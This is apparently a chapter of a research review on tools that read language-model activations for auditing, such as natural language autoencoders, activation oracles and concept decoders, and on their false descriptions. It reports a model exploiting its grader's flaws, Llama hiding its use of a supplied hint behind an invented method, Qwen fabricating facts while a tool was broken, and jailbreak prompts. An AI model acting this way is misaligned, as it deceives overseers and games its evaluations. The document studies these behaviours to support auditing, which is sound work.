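Training an NLA for longer can improve its reconstructions without consistently improving its descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing tested this on Qwen3-8B by training four versions of the NLA three times each, for 500 steps of reinforcement learning, and tracking the results on a range of tests. Every score rose sharply during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the test scores moved in different directions.

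Two of the scores rose early and then fell. For one, Qwen had to answer mathematics problems with just a number, and a judge checked whether the description of the activation just before the answer mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula. For the other, Qwen read prose written between 1700 and 1920, and the judge used the NLA's descriptions to place each passage in one of three periods. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations contain this information but that it doesn't help the reconstructor enough. Their descriptions are limited to 150 tokens, so a phrase that improves reconstruction slightly more can displace one that an auditor would find more useful. The early rise in both scores supports part of this explanation, since the verbalizer is unlikely to have learned to report information that the activations did not contain. Nobody has yet directly measured what replaced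 this information in the descriptions.

Two other scores hardly changed after the first 100 steps, and changing the NLA's design did not improve them either. One was for telling whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and the other was for estimating the age group of a blog's author. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the activations contain little more information that would help with either task. The hint test depends on what Qwen would have answered without the hint, which an activation may not encode. Age may be hard to infer even from the blog posts themselves. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the text directly, was much worse at judging age than at judging the historical period or the writer's native language.

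The third possibility is that training rewards the information but the verbalizer has not yet learned to include it in its descriptions. This fits the results of two tests on which scores kept improving for most of the run: finding the secret word in Taboo models and naming a concept that the researchers had added to the target's activations. More training, or a more efficient method, might raise these scores further.

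A developer therefore cannot use FVE alone to decide when to stop training. The best checkpoint for finding a hidden word may be worse than another at showing how the target solved a problem. Bazzani and Mossing recommend testing NLAs on many different tasks and hope for training objectives that better match auditors' needs.

### Turning a verbalizer into an oracle

An NLA describes an activation without being given a question, so its description may not answer an auditor's particular question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches by turning verbalizers into activation oracles. They took verbalizers for Opus 4.6 from four points in NLA training and trained each further on the LatentQA questions.

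For comparison, they prepared other copies of Opus 4.6 with a simpler task called PastLens, in which the model receives an activation and must reproduce up to 50 tokens of the text just before it. PastLens resembles the context prediction task that Karvonen and colleagues used for their oracles, and it needs no reconstructor or reinforcement learning. These copies then trained on the same questions.

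All the oracles that began as verbalizers did better than a copy of Opus 4.6 trained on the questions alone. However, more NLA training did not reliably make a better oracle, and sometimes the verbalizer taken straight after the warm start made a better one than later verbalizers did. PastLens was often about as good and took less computing power, but after two or three million examples, the oracles trained on it ignored the question on one test and reproduced the preceding text instead.

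Rewording a question could change an oracle's score by as much as 10%, so small differences between methods mean little. The question data were also narrow, which probably made the oracles less reliable. Bauer and colleagues had expected NLAs to be a better starting point for oracles, but the evidence so far is weak. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that an NLA is not currently the most practical way to build a strong oracle. They suggest training on more varied questions, or mixing the questions into the reinforcement learning instead of adding them afterwards.

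## Readers that must work through a list of concepts

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders answer in free text, so a person who doubts an answer can't easily find out what in the activation led to it. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Steinhardt proposed solving this by forcing the reader to work through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. Huang, Choi and colleagues, including Steinhardt, built such a reader at the research lab Transluce and described it in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025).

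The reader has two parts. An encoder reduces each of the target's activations to a few active concepts, without receiving the question. A decoder then answers the question from those concepts alone. Since the encoder cannot select concepts to suit one question, it has to learn concepts that help with many questions.

### How the encoder and decoder learn

The encoder has almost the same form as a sparse autoencoder. For an activation h, it computes

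c = TopK(E h + b)

h′ = D c

Each of the 32,768 rows of E is the direction of one concept. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the others to zero. With four concepts and only two kept, scores of (0.2, 3.1, 1.7, −0.4) would become (0, 3.1, 1.7, 0). Multiplying by the matrix D then adds up the kept concepts' vectors, weighted by their scores, and the sum is injected into the decoder. The decoder is a copy of the target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a small adapter. The encoder chooses 16 concepts for every token, so a 16-token message produces a list of up to 256 entries.

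This encoder learns a list of concepts that helps the decoder predict text, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns a list that can rebuild the activation. Each training example is a 48-token passage from the web. The target processes the first 32 tokens, the encoder receives the activations for tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder predicts the last 16. The loss has the same form as LatentQA's, with the concepts in place of the activations and the last 16 tokens in place of the answer. The decoder never receives the first 32 tokens as text, so any information about them has to reach it through the concepts. The encoder and decoder train together on unlabeled text.

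In a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts fell out of use. A concept that never reaches the top 16 has no effect on the loss, so ordinary training cannot revive it. Huang and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary loss. For each activation, it takes the 500 unused concepts whose directions match the activation best:

auxiliary loss = − (ε / 500) · sum of (Eᵢ · h) over those concepts

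Here Eᵢ is a concept's direction and ε is a small constant. Minimising this loss turns the unused directions towards h, which makes the encoder more likely to select them for similar activations later. With this loss, over 90% of the concepts stayed in use.

The decoder next learns to answer questions about what the target assumes about a user, such as their job or marital status, while the encoder stays fixed. In one example, the system message identifies the user as a woman, and the user then asks about brain fog. The decoder receives concepts from the user's message only and has to identify the assumed gender. Huang and colleagues trained the decoder on 78 user attributes and kept gender and age for testing.

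On those two attributes, the decoder did about as well as a LatentQA reader once the encoder had trained on at least 36 million tokens, even though the LatentQA reader received the full activations. The decoder performed poorly when a ready-made sparse autoencoder served as the encoder, which suggests that the encoder and decoder need to be trained together.

### More data helped, up to a point

A language model labelled the encoder's concepts using the same method as for sparse autoencoder features, and the researchers measured how well another model could predict a concept's activity in new passages from its label alone. This score rose with more training data but began to level off past 100 million tokens. With fewer than 36 million tokens, the encoder's concepts scored higher than those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same text. With more data, sparse autoencoders that kept 50 concepts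 active scored higher than the encoder.

To find the cause of the plateau, Huang and colleagues trained other sparse autoencoders to preserve the target's predictions instead of its activations. Those levelled off too, which points to the training task. They suggest that the task may be too easy to keep the encoder improving. The plateau is a problem for Steinhardt's case for such readers, which depends on their improving with scale, although a harder task might remove it.

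### Hidden hints and implanted concepts

One test checked whether the decoder could reveal that Llama had used a hint. The researchers first confirmed that Llama had not memorised 50 large prime numbers, such as the 9,973rd. They then asked for each one with the answer included in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut", and Llama answered correctly. When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a clever method instead.

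The decoder revealed the hint far more often, but it did best when the researchers bypassed the concept list and gave it the raw activations. The LatentQA reader came a close second. With the usual 16 concepts per token, the decoder succeeded noticeably only after training on the full 72 million tokens. The hint was also in the message whose activations the readers received, so they could have found it through text inversion alone.

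Text inversion cannot explain the results with implanted concepts. For each of 58 concepts, Huang and colleagues subtracted the activations for an unrelated paragraph from those for a paragraph about the concept. They added the difference to the activations for the message "Hi." and asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about anything specific. The decoder named something directly relevant much more often than the LatentQA reader did, or than Llama did when asked about its own thoughts.

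The list itself was less informative to a person. One of the best-matching concepts for denim had a label about jeans, but one of the best matches for dogs had a label about plural endings before the word "Worms". A sparse autoencoder's list contained directly relevant labels more often, and the researchers conclude that sparse autoencoders may still be the best source of concepts for people to study.

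Huang and colleagues also tested the decoder on prompts that had tricked Llama into giving harmful answers. On average, the decoder identified the harmful aim more often than the LatentQA reader or Llama did. Results varied greatly between kinds of attack. For one kind, bypassing the list of 16 concepts more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so such a list can leave out information an auditor needs.

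### A concept layer inside the target

A developer who trains a model from scratch can build the list of concepts into the model. The start-up Guide Labs places a concept layer between the transformer and the matrix that scores possible output tokens. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a version in which every prediction has to pass through concepts. The company's released model, Steerling-8B, relaxes this requirement slightly. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

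Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the details. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens within a block instead of always writing the next one, but the concept layer also works in ordinary models. It splits the transformer's final vector h into three parts:

h = known + discovered + remainder

The known part is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 concepts with labels. The discovered part is a similar sum for about 100,000 concepts that the model finds for itself, and the remainder is whatever those two leave out. Because the last step is linear, each concept adds a definite amount to the score of an output token y:

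contribution = activation of the concept · (concept's vector · W_y)

W_y is the output matrix's row for that token. If a concept has an activation of 0.5 and the product in brackets is 4, the concept adds 2 to the token's score. Setting that activation to zero while holding the other parts fixed lowers the score by 2.

The labels come from Atlas, an automated system that tagged over a trillion tokens of training text. Atlas marks which concepts occur in a passage but not at which token, so the training loss uses the probability that a concept is active at least once:

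P = 1 − product over tokens of (1 − p)

For a three-token passage with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, P is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training raises P for concepts that Atlas found in the passage and lowers it for the others. Other losses train the discovered concepts to represent what the known ones miss and discourage overlap between the two. Training also deletes the remainder at random so that the model does not depend on it.

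### The reported cost

Guide Labs reports that the concept layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. To measure the layer's effect on performance, the company trained series of smaller models with and without it. It found that, at equal compute, the models with the layer had a slightly higher prediction error, and that the gap did not grow with scale. But even the largest of these runs used less than 1% of Steerling-8B's compute, so they do not directly measure the gap at the full model's size.

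In Guide Labs' summary of the report (2026), Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%. Those six used roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute, so the gap can't be attributed to the concept layer alone. Steerling-8B scored higher than two of the three models that used about twice its compute, mainly because of its results in mathematics. The third, LLaDA 8B, which is also a diffusion model, averaged 61.8%.

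Forcing everything through concepts lowers accuracy more. When Guide Labs trained a smaller model without the remainder, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the same model with the remainder. The company therefore kept the remainder in the finished model, where the concept layer supplies 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to output scores. That figure includes both known and discovered concepts, so the share from labelled concepts must be lower.

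### What a listed concept proves

Both designs give a list of concepts alongside an answer. In a predictive concept decoder, the list limits what the decoder can learn from the activation, but it does not show that the target used those concepts or that their labels are right. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the target had information that the user was male, and the relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The decoder could evidently treat these as signs of a male user, but a person would see only two names. The researchers acknowledge that the encoder learns concepts that suit the decoder, a very rough stand-in for a human reader.

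A test on refusals shows how hard it is to infer the target's reasons from the list. Llama refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, a strongly active concept had a label that mentioned legal contexts. They count this as independent support for the decoder's answers because the labels came from a separate process. However, the label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may have been active for another reason. Even if the label is right, it explains only where the decoder got its answer, not why Llama refused.

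The case that a concept influenced an answer is stronger when someone has also intervened on the target model. Llama often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and on such questions, date-related concepts were among the most active over 90% of the time. Earlier work had found that suppressing date-related neurons in Llama corrected the error. The suppression experiment, rather than the list of active concepts, shows that dates contributed to the mistake.

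In Steerling-8B, a listed concept affects the output by an amount that anyone can calculate. The contributions add up exactly, but they would also do so if someone split any model's final vector into arbitrary parts and a remainder, so it matters whether training has made the parts meaningful. One objection, raised in a forum post about *Steerling-8B*, is that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable while the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This is not literally true of Steerling-8B, since every active concept changes the output scores. A decision could still depend on discovered concepts, the remainder, or a known concept that has taken on a meaning its label leaves out.

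Guide Labs calls this last possibility concept leakage and gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The calculated contribution would be correct, but the explanation would be incomplete. The company has some evidence from two checks that its labels are reasonable, though neither check can rule out a hidden second meaning. In the first, a language model rated how well each concept's label matches the words the concept promotes, and the average score was 3.77 out of 5. In the second, people rated Atlas's labels slightly above labels written by other people.

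The layer also comes after all the transformer's other layers, so it explains only the last step. For the sentence about webs, it might show that a concept for small numbers raised the score of "eight", but not the spider concept that led the model there. An outside reader at a middle layer could find the spider concept, but we would be less certain that the model used it.

If the listed concepts drove Steerling-8B's decisions, changing them should change those decisions predictably. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical messages in *Interpretability without actionability*. Of 132 dangerous cases written by a physician, the model initially recognised 47 and missed 85. They then set hazard-related concepts to fixed values. The best result, which oddly came from switching those concepts off, corrected 17 of the misses but turned 25 of the correct answers into misses. Switching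 off random concepts corrected 26 misses and caused 29, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study used keyword matching to decide whether a reply counted as a warning, so some of these changes may reflect wording more than judgement.

Guide Labs reports better results for a different task. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024, revised March 2026) writes that suppressing the responsible concepts cut Steerling-8B's harmful outputs from 80% to 29%. The two results may be compatible. Suppressing a concept just before the output can keep the model from writing about a topic, but recognising a medical emergency probably depends on earlier layers, which a change at the concept layer cannot affect.

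## Reading several layers, several tokens and the change between layers

Most language-model readers take activations from a single layer, so someone has to choose that layer in advance. If the choice is poor, the reader can lose most of its accuracy.

### Which layer to read

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* reports a test of every layer in four target models. Each target had a secret word from the Taboo test, and an oracle tried to name the word from one layer's activations at a time. All four oracles had trained on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through their targets.

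| Target | Number of layers | Where the oracle could find the word | Training depths inside that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | Layers 9 to 32 | 50% and 75% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | Layers 37 to 58, roughly | 75% only |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | Layers 10 to 21, roughly | 25% only |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | Layers 31 to 59 | 50% and 75% |

No fixed rule for choosing a layer, such as always reading the middle one, would suit all four models. On Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle named the word 6% of the time from activations halfway through the model and 41% of the time from those three-quarters of the way through. The oracle had trained on both depths, so unfamiliarity does not explain the difference. On Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell in the second half of the model, even though the oracle had trained on a layer there.

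The oracles also worked on layers they weren't trained on. On each model, the best layer was one of these, and it beat the best training layer by three to five percentage points. The test used only 100 samples per layer, so differences of that size may be noise.

Bauer and colleagues used their wider set of tests, AObench, to compare oracles trained on different layers of Qwen3-8B. Performance peaked at layer 22, which is 62% of the way through the model and within the range where the Taboo oracle did best. Reading layer 22 instead of layer 18 raised the AObench score by 0.025.

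The layer that is best on average can be a bad choice for a particular piece of information. Bazzani and Mossing trained their standard natural language autoencoder on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. For six of the Taboo models, whose secret words included "snow", "moon" and "flag", its descriptions revealed the word more reliably when it was given an activation from an early layer. The autoencoder had never trained on early layers, so the word must have been much easier to read there.

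Depth can also affect whether an interpreter finds the reason for a habit or only the habit itself. The version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited its grader's flaws had learned about them from documents describing an invented Oxford study. The mid-depth NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained sometimes named this study, while the deeper ones mentioned only the resulting habits. Earlier research on the same model had also found no features for the grader's biases in the later layers. This may be because the model represents the reason for a habit before the habit itself, much as the Gemma model represents "spider" before "legs". An auditor who read only the later layers would see the habits but not the reason for them.

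### Several layers at once

A reader that receives several layers together does not depend on one choice of depth. The simplest way to build one is to give an oracle more placeholders. *Reading Between the Layers*, an update on a solo research project, arranges the activations in blocks:

input = [layer L₁: v₁, …, v_K] [layer L₂: v₁, …, v_K] … [layer L_N: v₁, …, v_K]

Reading K tokens from each of N layers requires N × K placeholders in the oracle's prompt. Ten tokens from six layers take up 60 positions, compared with ten for a single layer. The oracle's attention steps can then select the most useful layer for a question or combine information from several.

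The project trained oracles for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on seven yes-or-no tasks they had not trained on. For Qwen3-4B, the single-layer oracle averaged about 65% accuracy. Reading three layers raised this to about 72%, and reading six raised it to as much as 76.4%. Accuracy on the training tasks hardly changed. The multi-layer oracles still did better when trained on about 400,000 examples, compared with about a million for the single-layer oracle.

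Accuracy rose most on two simple questions, whether a text was in English and whether a sentence was about one individual, from about 60% to between 80% and 90%. *Reading Between the Layers* suggests that the target may compute such properties in early layers, so an oracle that reads only the middle of the model could miss them. If so, the extra layers may have helped mainly because they included an early one, and an oracle trained on a single early layer might do equally well. The project did not test this or measure whether its oracles combined information across layers.

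Bauer and colleagues' results suggest that choosing the right layer accounts for much of the benefit. When they gave their oracle five neighbouring layers, 21 to 25, the gain over layer 18 grew from 0.025 to about 0.05. The improvement was largest on tasks that compare a fine-tuned model with its original. But the longer prompts slowed training, and they say a single layer at about 65% depth gives most of the gain, though the best depth may vary with the model and the task.

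*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (Choi and colleagues at Transluce, August 2026) describes a more extensive method, which copies activations from every layer of the target into the matching layer of the oracle. Each vector therefore enters the oracle at a layer whose weights already process vectors of that kind, and one placeholder should be enough for all of a token's layers.

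### A stack of 28 layers, with one to rebuild

Bazzani and Mossing's 28-layer reader applies the same idea to NLAs, but its reconstructor rebuilds only one of the layers:

(h₈, h₉, …, h₃₅) → description → rebuilt h₂₄

This version found the six early-layer secret words more often than the standard NLA did. It was also better at naming a concept that the researchers had added to the target's activations at layer 12, although they point out that this is unsurprising because it receives layer 12 directly. On the other tests, it did about as well as the standard NLA or better.

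To get more from the other layers, Bazzani and Mossing had the reconstructor rebuild layers 8, 12, 16 and 20 as well. In one version, they added four tokens to the end of its prompt and rebuilt one layer from each of the last five positions. In the other, they rebuilt each layer from the reconstructor's own activation at the same depth. Neither version clearly improved the test scores.

They do not explain this result, but the structure of the residual stream suggests a reason. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the vector at layer 24 probably retains much of what earlier layers added. A description good enough to rebuild layer 24 may already rebuild the earlier layers fairly well, in which case the extra targets would hardly change which descriptions earn a high reward. The length limit on descriptions could matter too, because including a detail about layer 8 would mean leaving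 something else out. The experiment included no targets above layer 24, so it does not show whether rebuilding later layers would help.

### Several tokens at once

Some information is spread over many tokens. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, and a judge scored the answers out of 5. The original oracle averaged 1.26 when given only the last token's activation and 2.10 when given activations from the last 50 tokens. With about 20 tokens, it matched Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text. False statements also declined roughly in proportion to the number of activations supplied.

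Reading more tokens does not always help. On the Taboo test, the oracle that Karvonen and colleagues trained only on the LatentQA data did much better with one well-chosen token than with the whole prompt. More tokens also make text inversion easier, since each activation encodes something about its own word.

*Attention pooling* avoids giving the reader a separate vector for every token. Bazzani and Mossing added a small attention step that compresses all the earlier tokens' layer-24 activations into one vector, z. For the token at position t,

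z = sum over earlier tokens s of weight(s) · W_V h(s)

weight(s) = softmax of τ · cosine(h(t), W_K h(s))

Reinforcement learning trains the matrices W_K and W_V and the number τ together with the verbalizer. W_K determines which earlier tokens count as relevant to the current one, and W_V determines what each contributes to the summary. A larger τ concentrates the weight on the best match. For two earlier tokens with cosines of 0.8 and 0.3, a τ of 2 gives weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, while a τ of 10 gives the first token over 99% of the weight.

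The verbalizer receives z as a 29th vector after the 28 layers, and the reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24 at the current token. Compared with the 28-layer version, pooling made it easier to tell from the descriptions when a passage of prose was written, and the other scores were about the same. Pooling plausibly helps here because vocabulary and spelling throughout a passage give clues to its age, while any one word may give none.

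### Why twelve tokens led to quoting

Bazzani and Mossing's 12-token NLA, described earlier, receives each token's activation directly and rebuilds only the last one. They trained it twice. It too was better at dating prose and showed no clear difference on the other tests, except that it did worse on Taboo early in training.

The verbalizer can quote so much of the text because it has a separate activation for each token, and an activation usually contains a good deal of information about its own token. Copying the text also helps reconstruction, because the reconstructor is a language model that can process the target's recent words much as the target did and arrive at a similar activation.

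Attention pooling makes this shortcut harder to use. It mixes all the earlier tokens into one vector, and their exact words and order should be much harder to recover from that. This is some reason to prefer pooling when a designer wants information from several tokens without rewarding quotation, although both versions gave similar results on the tests.

### Averaging over a window

A simpler way to combine tokens is to average their activations, which also reduces the number of descriptions needed for a long transcript. For a window of w tokens ending at position t, Bazzani and Mossing compute

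average = (1/w) · sum of h(s) / |h(s)| over the w tokens

They do this separately for each of the 28 layers. Dividing each activation by its length stops a few unusually long ones from dominating the average.

Whether averaging helps depends on how many tokens encode the information. Suppose that a concept has a strength of 1 at every token that encodes it, and that each token also has unrelated content with a strength of 1. The unrelated content points in a different direction at each token, so much of it cancels out, and its strength in the average falls to about 1/√w. If n tokens in the window encode the concept, its strength in the average is n/w. Relative to the unrelated content, that is

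(n/w) ÷ (1/√w) = n/√w

The table gives this ratio for a concept at one token and for a concept that spans 16 neighbouring tokens. In the second case, the window covers as many of the 16 tokens as it can.

| Window width | Concept at one token | Concept over 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 2 |
| 256 | 0.06 | 1 |

Averaging activations over a window of tokens always weakens a concept that is present at only one token. It strengthens a concept that spans several tokens until the window is longer than the span, and then weakens it. Real activations follow this pattern less closely, because neighbouring tokens have related content that doesn't cancel out.

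Bazzani and Mossing found both patterns. In the Taboo models, the secret word appeared in descriptions far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else, and wider windows steadily reduced the chance of finding it. The other pattern appeared in clerical tasks that Qwen3-8B could not complete because a tool was broken. Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases where Qwen invented the missing fact without admitting it, then averaged the activations around the invention. Descriptions of any token in the invented passage were about equally likely to indicate that Qwen was making something up. More descriptions indicated this as the window widened, until the window extended beyond the passage.

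A standard verbalizer never trains on averages, so Bazzani and Mossing also trained a version that does. Three-quarters of its examples used a single token, and the rest used windows of 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens. With wide windows, this version was better than the 28-layer version at finding secret words and added concepts. With single tokens, it was about as good on most tests and better on Taboo, though they do not know why. They did not use the clerical tasks to compare designs because those scores varied too much between training runs.

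The best window width depends on the search. Someone looking for a sustained activity, such as inventing records, could use wide windows, but finding a secret that appears at one token needs narrow ones. An auditor who does not know what to look for would have to use several widths.

### Describing the change between layers

All these designs describe what has accumulated in the residual stream by a certain point, but not what the layers in between did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list this as one of the limits of NLAs, which currently do not show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm the model follows.

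In August 2026, Hao, in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, proposed a *natural language transcoder* to fill this gap. It works like an NLA, but its input is the difference between the activations at two layers:

Δ = h_M − h_N, where layer M comes after layer N

The verbalizer describes Δ, and the reconstructor rebuilds Δ from the description. For the spider sentence, a good description of the change from layer 20 to layer 29 might be that the model moved from the concept of a spider to its legs, and then to the number eight.

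Hao's first experiment covered the whole of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Δ was the change from the embedding to the output of the last of its 24 layers. Hao expected describing the whole model's behaviour to be easier than accounting exactly for a few layers.

Training again began with written summaries. A teacher model received the text, the logit lens's top words before and after the 24 layers, and the words whose scores had risen or fallen most. The teacher wrote two or three points about what the target model had strengthened or suppressed, any ambiguity it had resolved, and what it was about to write. The verbalizer received only Δ. Reinforcement learning then compared eight descriptions of each change.

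On 5,000 new examples, the FVE rose from 0.119 after training on the written summaries to 0.503 after reinforcement learning. Agreement with the target's top choice for the next token rose from 11.9% to 29.5%. The FVE is not directly comparable with the 0.6 to 0.8 that NLAs reach, because Hao calculated it on the changes without first scaling them to the same length.

Hao then checked 100 descriptions to see whether the predicted continuation was plausible in context and whether the tokens described as promoted or suppressed really were.

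| | Token claims correct | Token claims wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation plausible | 20 | 28 |
| Continuation implausible | 28 | 24 |

Only 20 descriptions passed both checks. Each check had 48 passes, so about 23 descriptions would pass both if the two were unrelated (0.48 × 0.48 = 0.23). A plausible continuation was therefore no evidence that the claims about the computation were correct. This is a serious problem because plausibility is easier for a person to judge than the correctness of those claims.

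The transcoder did best when few continuations were possible, as when "of" had to follow "ranks" in a phrase about athletics, or when the text had stayed on one narrow topic. It often correctly predicted that a date or a name came next but gave the wrong one. It also described some tokens as promoted when their scores had fallen, because they were among the model's final choices. Hao notes that different texts can produce similar changes, so a verbalizer that receives only Δ may be unable to distinguish those texts.

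The choice of layers also makes this a weak test of the basic idea. The embedding encodes little more than the current token, so subtracting it from the final activation probably leaves something close to the final activation, and describing that is similar to what an NLA already does. A short stack of layers in the middle of a model would be a more interesting test, because both activations there contain a lot of information and the difference between them is what matters. Hao has not yet tried this and plans first to repeat the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model.

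### One reader for many layers or one for each

Training a separate NLA for every layer would take a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs for the reinforcement learning of one NLA for Gemma-3-27B. At that rate, reinforcement learning for all 62 layers would take about three months on the same hardware.

Sharing one reader across layers seems to lose little accuracy. The model card *Oracle Lens* describes a set of readers for Qwen3.6-27B, one of which covers every fourth layer from 20 to 60. That reader trained on 20,000 examples per layer and averaged 0.178. The best single-layer reader scored 0.188 after training on 100,000 examples, and a version of it trained on 30,000 scored 0.172. These gaps are too small to rank the readers with confidence, but they are no evidence that each layer needs its own reader. The oracles also succeeded on layers absent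 from their training, which suggests that one reader can cover several layers.

A shared reader can take the layers one at a time or all together. If it takes them one at a time, it gives a separate answer for each layer, so a person can see where a concept first appears and where it fades. This takes a lot of computation if the answers are long. Describing 28 layers separately at 150 tokens each would take 4,200 tokens, while a reader that receives all 28 together writes a single 150-token description.

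The single description does not show which layer a claim came from. A reader with 28 activations also has more material for drawing its own conclusions, and it could connect facts that the target held at different layers but never combined. Bazzani and Mossing's tests do not directly measure whether this happens.

For questions with short answers, the evidence favours a shared reader that takes one layer at a time, at a few depths where a sweep has shown that it works. But researchers can only run a sweep using information they already know is there, and the six secret words show that the best depth for most information can be wrong for a particular secret. When nobody knows what hidden information the target might contain, it is reasonable to start by reading many layers together. Single-layer readings can then locate any information found.

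## False statements in readings and how to reduce them

Language-model readers often write fluent descriptions that contain false statements, a failure called confabulation. Bazzani and Mossing give an example from their standard NLA for Qwen3-8B. The text is a notice about a university event. The winner will get Cornell gift cards, and the organisers will acknowledge students who have completed three years of Korean courses. The notice breaks off at "the Korean Language Program would like to raise awareness of". The table compares some of the NLA's claims with the notice.

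| Claim in the description | In the notice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The event promotes Korean language study in the US | A Korean language programme is holding it, with Cornell gift cards as a prize | True |
| The text includes "We hope this event raises awareness of" | The same idea in other words | Near |
| The event promotes a Korean language club | It promotes a language programme | Near |
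| The universities involved are UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago | The gift cards are from Cornell | False |
| The aim is to encourage Korean students from China to take part | No sign of this | Unsupported |

The description is right about the subject, roughly right about the wording and wrong about the place. Someone without the notice could not tell which parts to believe.

### How often descriptions are wrong

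Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on web-style text, including a passage about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims about each text and judged them, with occasional mistakes. About 64% of claims about themes, such as records of the Joseon dynasty, were right. The figure was 28% for entities, such as a historical figure called Jungjong, and 24% for details, such as quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, the NLA mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the Korean title of the dynasty's annals, which the passage did not name.

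Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also generated descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and found that the more often a claim in the final token's description appeared in the earlier ones, the more likely it was to be true. They then deleted claims one at a time and ran the shortened descriptions through the reconstructor. Deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences were noisy within any single text, so deletion is only a weak test of a particular claim.

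The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training in the Claude NLAs, although training should remove false claims if true ones help reconstruction more. The results for open models are worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had another language model compare each claim with the source text. In the four released NLAs, it judged between 76% and 93% of claims to be contradicted or unsupported by the text. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models with the published method, this share rose as reconstruction improved. The two studies used different models, texts and judges, so it is unclear why the rate stayed flat in one and rose in the other.

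A claim that the text does not support could still be true of the activation, which may encode a thought that the text does not express. But many of the errors are simply made up. One text gave the real name of the musician Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description from the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B gave three different real names, all wrong, but correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name. This kind of information can be very useful. Given only the descriptions from the released NLAs, a judge picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

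An activation may not encode many of the details in a verbalizer's description of it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports that, in tests on Qwen2.5-7B, probes recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general topic, after correcting for chance. A verbalizer that has learned to write specific sentences will probably fill such gaps with plausible details.

A question to an activation oracle can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles why the target model had given a particular answer about bypassing electronic locks, and its output was an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. They find such errors harder to interpret than an NLA's because the oracle can generate a plausible story around the question.

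### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can get a high reconstruction score by identifying the right activation, even if its account of that activation's role is false. They imagine a description claiming that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. Those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not change the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed vector.

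They interpret the deletion results in the same way. Related false claims help reconstruction more than unrelated ones because their wording is closer to the right region. True claims help most because they are usually closest. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment did not test claims about what the model was doing.

Denamganaï tested the distinction on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test gives a candidate description c to the reconstructor R and compares the result with the real activation h:

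score = cosine of the angle between R(c) and h

For each of 40 conversations, the NLA's description was compared with descriptions of eight other activations, and it won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had a language model change one claim in the description and leave almost everything else alone, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original won against the altered version only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

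The reconstructor was more sensitive to harmless changes of wording than to a false claim. Changing one claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average, while light rewording that kept every claim the same increased it by 1.78 degrees. Substituting a description of another activation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

The test favors the NLA in one respect, because it compares the reconstructor's output with the real activation, which a person reading the description does not have. But Denamganaï assumes that the original description is true. Lek and colleagues found that the text did not support 93% of the claims from a released NLA for the same model. If the original claim was false, the test compares two false claims, and even a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer the original. The 60.2% may therefore underestimate how well the reconstructor can separate true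 claims from false ones.

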